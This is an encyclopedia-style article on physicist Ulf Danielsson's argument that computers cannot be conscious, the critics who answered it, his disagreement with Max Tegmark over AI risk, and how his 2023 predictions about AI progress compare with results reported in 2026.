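The International Astronomical Union named an asteroid after him in 2026, one of ten named after Swedes that year. Danielsson told Björkman, in *Asteroid named after Uppsala physicist*, that 15308 Ulfdanielsson is about three kilometres across and orbits between Mars and Jupiter. A survey involving Uppsala astronomers discovered it on 17 March 1993, but Danielsson thought it was a coincidence that he got this one. It is too faint to see without a powerful telescope, but he hopes to photograph it one day when it is closest to the Earth.

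## How did he come to write about consciousness and AI, and what does he claim?

Danielsson came to the subject through physics. He uses mathematics to study the universe, and he thought many scientists were so impressed by its success that they had begun to mistake their models for reality. In *Världen själv* (2020) he called physical reality "the world itself" to distinguish it from the models. He then applied the distinction to minds, arguing that a program that models a mind is not itself a mind.

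He opens the book with what he calls a secret: living beings are not machines, mathematics exists only in our heads, the world is real and not a simulation, computers cannot think, consciousness is not an illusion, and the will is not free. Most of these claims are also chapter titles. In the German edition, *Die Welt an sich* (2022), the chapter on computers is the longest, at about 50 of some 220 pages.

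Danielsson was interested in living things before he was interested in physics. At six, he wanted to be a biologist. At nine, he was given an aquarium of tropical fish, and he fed caterpillars on nettles until they became butterflies. He later decided that the deepest questions lay elsewhere, but by the time he wrote the book, he regarded life and consciousness as the most astonishing physical phenomena we know.

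### From models to minds

Danielsson defines physics as the study of the world in all its aspects. Many physicists would say that physics is the basis of everything else. He goes further and says that physics is everything, because our bodies, thoughts and even scientific models are parts of the world. He believes that there is no reality outside matter, but that we understand very little of what matter can do.

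Danielsson argues that laws of nature and mathematics belong to our descriptions of the world. An apple falls without calculating anything. Newton explained the fall by a force and Einstein by the curvature of spacetime, but the new explanation didn't change how apples fall. Danielsson compares the belief that mathematics exists independently of us to belief in God. But he doesn't think science is arbitrary. According to Messina, in *The World Itself by Ulf Danielsson*, he favours "internal realism", the view that there is one objective world but more than one good way to describe it.

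His account of consciousness draws on the German philosopher Hans Jonas. According to Jonas, people in early times saw life everywhere and found death mysterious. Once astronomers had found that the universe consists mostly of dead matter, life became the mystery. Philosophers such as Descartes responded with dualism, which splits a person into a mechanical body and an immaterial soul. The split also suited scientists, who could imagine themselves looking at the world from outside. Then the theory of evolution showed that humans are continuous with other animals, and it became hard to say when in their evolution a soul could have entered.

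Danielsson thinks it is contradictory to drop the soul, keep the machine and call consciousness an illusion, because an illusion needs someone to be deceived by it. He concludes that consciousness, meaning first-person experience, is real and physical, and that physics must come to include it. He expects this to require a change in physics as large as those brought by Newton's mechanics or quantum theory.

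Danielsson suspects that many people who reject the soul have brought it back under the name of information. If a mind is information, one could in principle upload it to a computer and live for ever. He calls both ideas wishful thinking. He points out that people tend to compare the universe to the most advanced technology they have, which was clockwork in the nineteenth century and is the computer now.

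### Why a body is not a program

He opposes the computational theory of mind, which holds that the brain's activity is computation and that a suitable program could therefore have a mind. On this view, it would not matter whether nerve cells or silicon chips carried out the steps.

Danielsson argues that DNA doesn't support this picture, even though it looks like a program for building an organism. A computer keeps its program separate from the machinery that reads it, whereas in a living cell, as Publishers Weekly quotes him, "there is no clear boundary" between the two. Something in the cell also has to determine when a stretch of DNA is used, and the sequence itself may not contain that information. A complete copy of someone's genetic code would therefore not be enough to recreate the person.

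In a related argument, he says that physicists and computers can both manipulate symbols according to formal rules, but the symbols mean something only when someone connects them to things in the world. In a passage that Messina quotes, he writes that "the connection is always made in a brain of flesh and blood". This resembles a well-known argument by the philosopher John Searle, whose work Danielsson discusses. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

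Danielsson also asks whether living things do something that no computer could do. One chapter is about the limits of computation, and in it he tells of a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once set a group of his colleagues. They had to find positive whole numbers A, B and C for which

A/(B + C) + B/(A + C) + C/(A + B) = 4.

The smallest solution has numbers of about 80 digits, so trying one combination after another is hopeless, even though the equation looks like a school exercise. Mathematicians can solve it with cleverer methods, but they have proved that no program can determine for every whole-number equation whether a solution exists.

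Limits like this one apply to computers. To conclude anything about minds, one would have to show that living things can get past them. Danielsson turns to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described organisms as systems that anticipate the future and act accordingly, and thought that no computation could fully capture this. If Rosen is right, Danielsson writes, organisms are real examples of mathematics that no one can compute. He keeps this conditional, and asks how anything new could enter a world made only of atoms and empty space. Computers also make predictions and act on them, so anticipation alone doesn't show that organisms can do something computers can't.

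### The critics

The philosopher Lars Bergström (2020), who had also reviewed Danielsson's 2015 book, agreed with him in a review titled *Världen själv* that the computational theory of mind does not explain how calculations could produce experiences, and that it makes no testable predictions. But he found no argument for the claim that machines cannot be conscious.

Bergström wrote that after 25 pages on Descartes, Searle, Alan Turing and others, Danielsson concludes that physics has not yet explained how consciousness arises. Danielsson then adds that consciousness evolved because it helps organisms survive. Bergström thought this was probably true but an anticlimax, since it is compatible with some future machines being conscious. Danielsson seems to suspect that experience requires carbon rather than silicon. Bergström replied that, if so, someone who wanted a conscious machine could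 try building one partly out of carbon compounds.

Danielsson's best reply is his original distinction between models and reality. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, to use a common illustration, and he sees no reason why a simulated brain should feel anything. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a calculator really calculates, and a chess program really plays chess. Danielsson thinks a mind is like the storm, because experience belongs to a body, while his opponents think it is like the calculation. The distinction doesn't settle who is right, because it applies equally to both examples.

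Danielsson's starting point, that everything is physics, creates a second difficulty. On that view, a computer is a physical object as well as a model, with currents, heat and a place in the world. He would need to name the physical property that gives brains experience and then show that no artefact could have it. He has not done so, and says that physics is far from such an explanation.

He has therefore given reasons to doubt that computation alone is enough for consciousness, but hardly any to think that no machine could ever be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) found that people often confuse these two claims. It sorted 14 objections to conscious AI by how much each would prove if correct. Some count only against the claim that computational organisation determines consciousness, and leave open that a digital computer might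 be conscious for another reason, such as its hardware. Others would make consciousness in a digital computer unlikely in practice, and the strongest would make it impossible. Danielsson's point about models belongs in the first group, but his chapter title, "Computers have no consciousness", sounds like the last.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended the more cautious version in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Noema, 2026), where he argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also warned that if we confuse ourselves with our machines, we overestimate them and underestimate ourselves, which is close to what Danielsson had said three years earlier.

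Danielsson had complained that the computational theory makes no testable predictions, but his own view is hardly more testable. He suggested that a computer without consciousness would have trouble following a discussion of what it is like to be conscious. Bergström answered that this depends on the computer's programming. Chatbots now discuss the subject fluently because they have learned from human writing about it, so Bergström was right that such a test shows little either way.

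Bergström also found inconsistencies in what Danielsson says about laws and mathematics. If numbers exist only in our brains, it is hard to see how a finite number of cells can hold infinitely many of them. People usually deny free will because they think laws of nature determine everything that happens, but Danielsson denies it while holding that there are no such laws outside our models. Internal realism gives him a partial answer, since he can say that nature has real regularities and that we supply only the way they are written down. This weakens Bergström's point about free will, but it also weakens Danielsson's startling claim that there are no laws of nature.

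*We Can Only Imagine*, a review for PopMatters, objects that defining physics as the science of everything makes the argument circular, because the definition already includes consciousness. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but no definition of physics can settle whether a mind can exist apart from a living body. The review is less convincing about movement, which Danielsson had proposed as a better starting point than intelligence for thinking about consciousness. It replies that paralysed people are conscious and that worms can move. That would refute movement as a test of consciousness, but Danielsson had offered it only as a place to begin.

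The PopMatters reviewer also accused Danielsson of misrepresenting the philosopher Daniel Dennett as thinking consciousness is merely an illusion. The reviewer says Dennett believes that a sufficiently complex brain gives rise to real sensations. Danielsson's reading has some basis, because Dennett did defend a position called illusionism. But Dennett meant that consciousness is not what it seems to be, not that nobody is conscious, and "merely an illusion" obscures that difference.

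Most reviewers outside philosophy liked the book. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and called the argument persuasive. Emilia Margoni also recommended it in *Camus e la meccanica quantistica* (2024), but she thought Danielsson didn't really refute the theories he rejects and instead accepted that creatures with bodies like ours will never understand everything.

### The disagreement with Max Tegmark

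Margoni suggested reading the book as a reply to Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), Tegmark argued that the universe is a mathematical structure and doesn't merely obey mathematics. He also accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Danielsson thinks this may comfort people who find our world too small, but doesn't help anyone understand the one universe that exists.

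In his list of recommended reading, Danielsson called Tegmark's book a counterpoint to his own. He had no objection to its strictly scientific content but found its "existential conclusions" foreign. In a recommendation printed by Bellevue Literary Press, Tegmark called Danielsson's book beautifully written and its views on intelligence, consciousness and reality "diametrically opposite to mine".

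The two physicists use much the same mathematics but disagree about what it means. Their disagreement matters for minds because, if reality is nothing but mathematical structure, a computer that reproduces the structure of a brain would seem to leave nothing out. Danielsson rejects this conclusion because he thinks the world is more than the mathematics that describes it.

### The AI debate of 2023

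In spring 2023 AI became a subject of general debate in Sweden, partly because of Tegmark. He had promoted an open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development, which had more than 33,000 signatures by August, according to Olsson's *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate* (2023). On 1 August, Tegmark said on the radio series *Sommar* that the AI we are trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Olle Häggström confirmed the quotation in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (2024), but disagreed with a writer who had used it to portray Tegmark as a doomsayer.

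That spring, Danielsson set out the position he already held in an opinion piece in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, warning against humanising the new technology. The media archive of Uppsala's theoretical physicists also lists a radio item from May, *Kan artificiell intelligens få ett mänskligt medvetande?* ("Can artificial intelligence acquire a human consciousness?"). The listing names no guests, so it is uncertain whether he took part.

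He explained his views more fully to Uppsala University in September 2023. He said that people who thought machines would save humanity and people who thought they would destroy it were making the same mistake of overestimating what machines can do. He traced this to the error he had written about in 2020, confusing a simulation with reality.

He thought the first fears were exaggerated. Six months earlier some people had thought the end of the world was near, but now, he said, "we don't talk about [ChatGPT] much anymore". Its shortcomings had persisted for months, which suggested to him that progress was not exponential and that AI systems would not suddenly take over. He did take seriously the dangers of autonomous missiles and of people using AI to impersonate others on social media.

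The missile example shows a gap in his reasoning. A missile can kill without being conscious, and an AI system could be dangerous, or make discoveries, without experiencing anything. The argument in *Världen själv* is about whether machines have minds, while Tegmark is warning about what they may be able to do. A reader can therefore accept everything Danielsson says about consciousness and still share Tegmark's concern.

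Häggström reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. In *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023*, an afterword to his book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), he wrote that he expected AI to transform society within a decade or two, perhaps sooner, and that the outcome could be almost unlimited good or human extinction. He was impressed that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, could prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Because the proof had to rhyme, GPT-4 could not simply repeat a textbook, and Häggström thought the result might deserve to be called real understanding, though he acknowledged this was controversial. Danielsson would presumably say that the understanding was in the reader. The two men share a publisher, Fri Tanke, but there is no known direct exchange between them about AI.

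### AI in research

Danielsson was more positive about AI as a tool. He thought it could help optimise energy systems and deal with the climate crisis if people gave it well-defined problems with clear rules. When much was left open, he said, "things don't go well".

Physicists use programs that manipulate symbols to solve equations. Danielsson welcomed better ones as long as they were reliable, but he had seen students and even postdoctoral researchers rely on them too much. He said that a program may do in a fraction of a second a calculation that takes a person hours, but that the person who works through it gains the understanding needed to ask the next question. In Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), two winners of the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine similarly welcomed AI on condition that researchers use it as a tool and don't depend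 on it entirely.

Early in 2023 Danielsson had also written about studies that found research was becoming less innovative. He feared AI would make this worse, because it was "not certain that pattern-recognition AI systems will make the really big discoveries".

### How his expectations have fared

His impression that interest in ChatGPT was fading was wrong. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Progress did not stall either. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research, and found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is exponential growth by this measure and over this short period. As Danielsson expected, AI systems have not taken over, but he had based that expectation largely on a slowdown that did not come.

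The doubt about big discoveries has not held up in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and proving that it is well defined is half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). The committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

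That complaint could support Danielsson's worry that AI mostly reworks what others have done. But another proof from the same month, of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's model, is harder to describe that way. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

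Danielsson's claim about clear rules was more accurate. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and a computer can check the proof. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, which is less clearly defined. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. *TasteVal* is evidence against his claim, since its tasks were also open-ended and the best model used computing power more efficiently than the human experts did.

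These results show what AI can do, but they don't help settle whether it is conscious. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether the system that produced it experienced anything, so Danielsson could accept all of these results without changing his argument about minds. His latest known statements on AI are from September 2023, so it is unclear whether he has since changed his expectations about what the technology can do.
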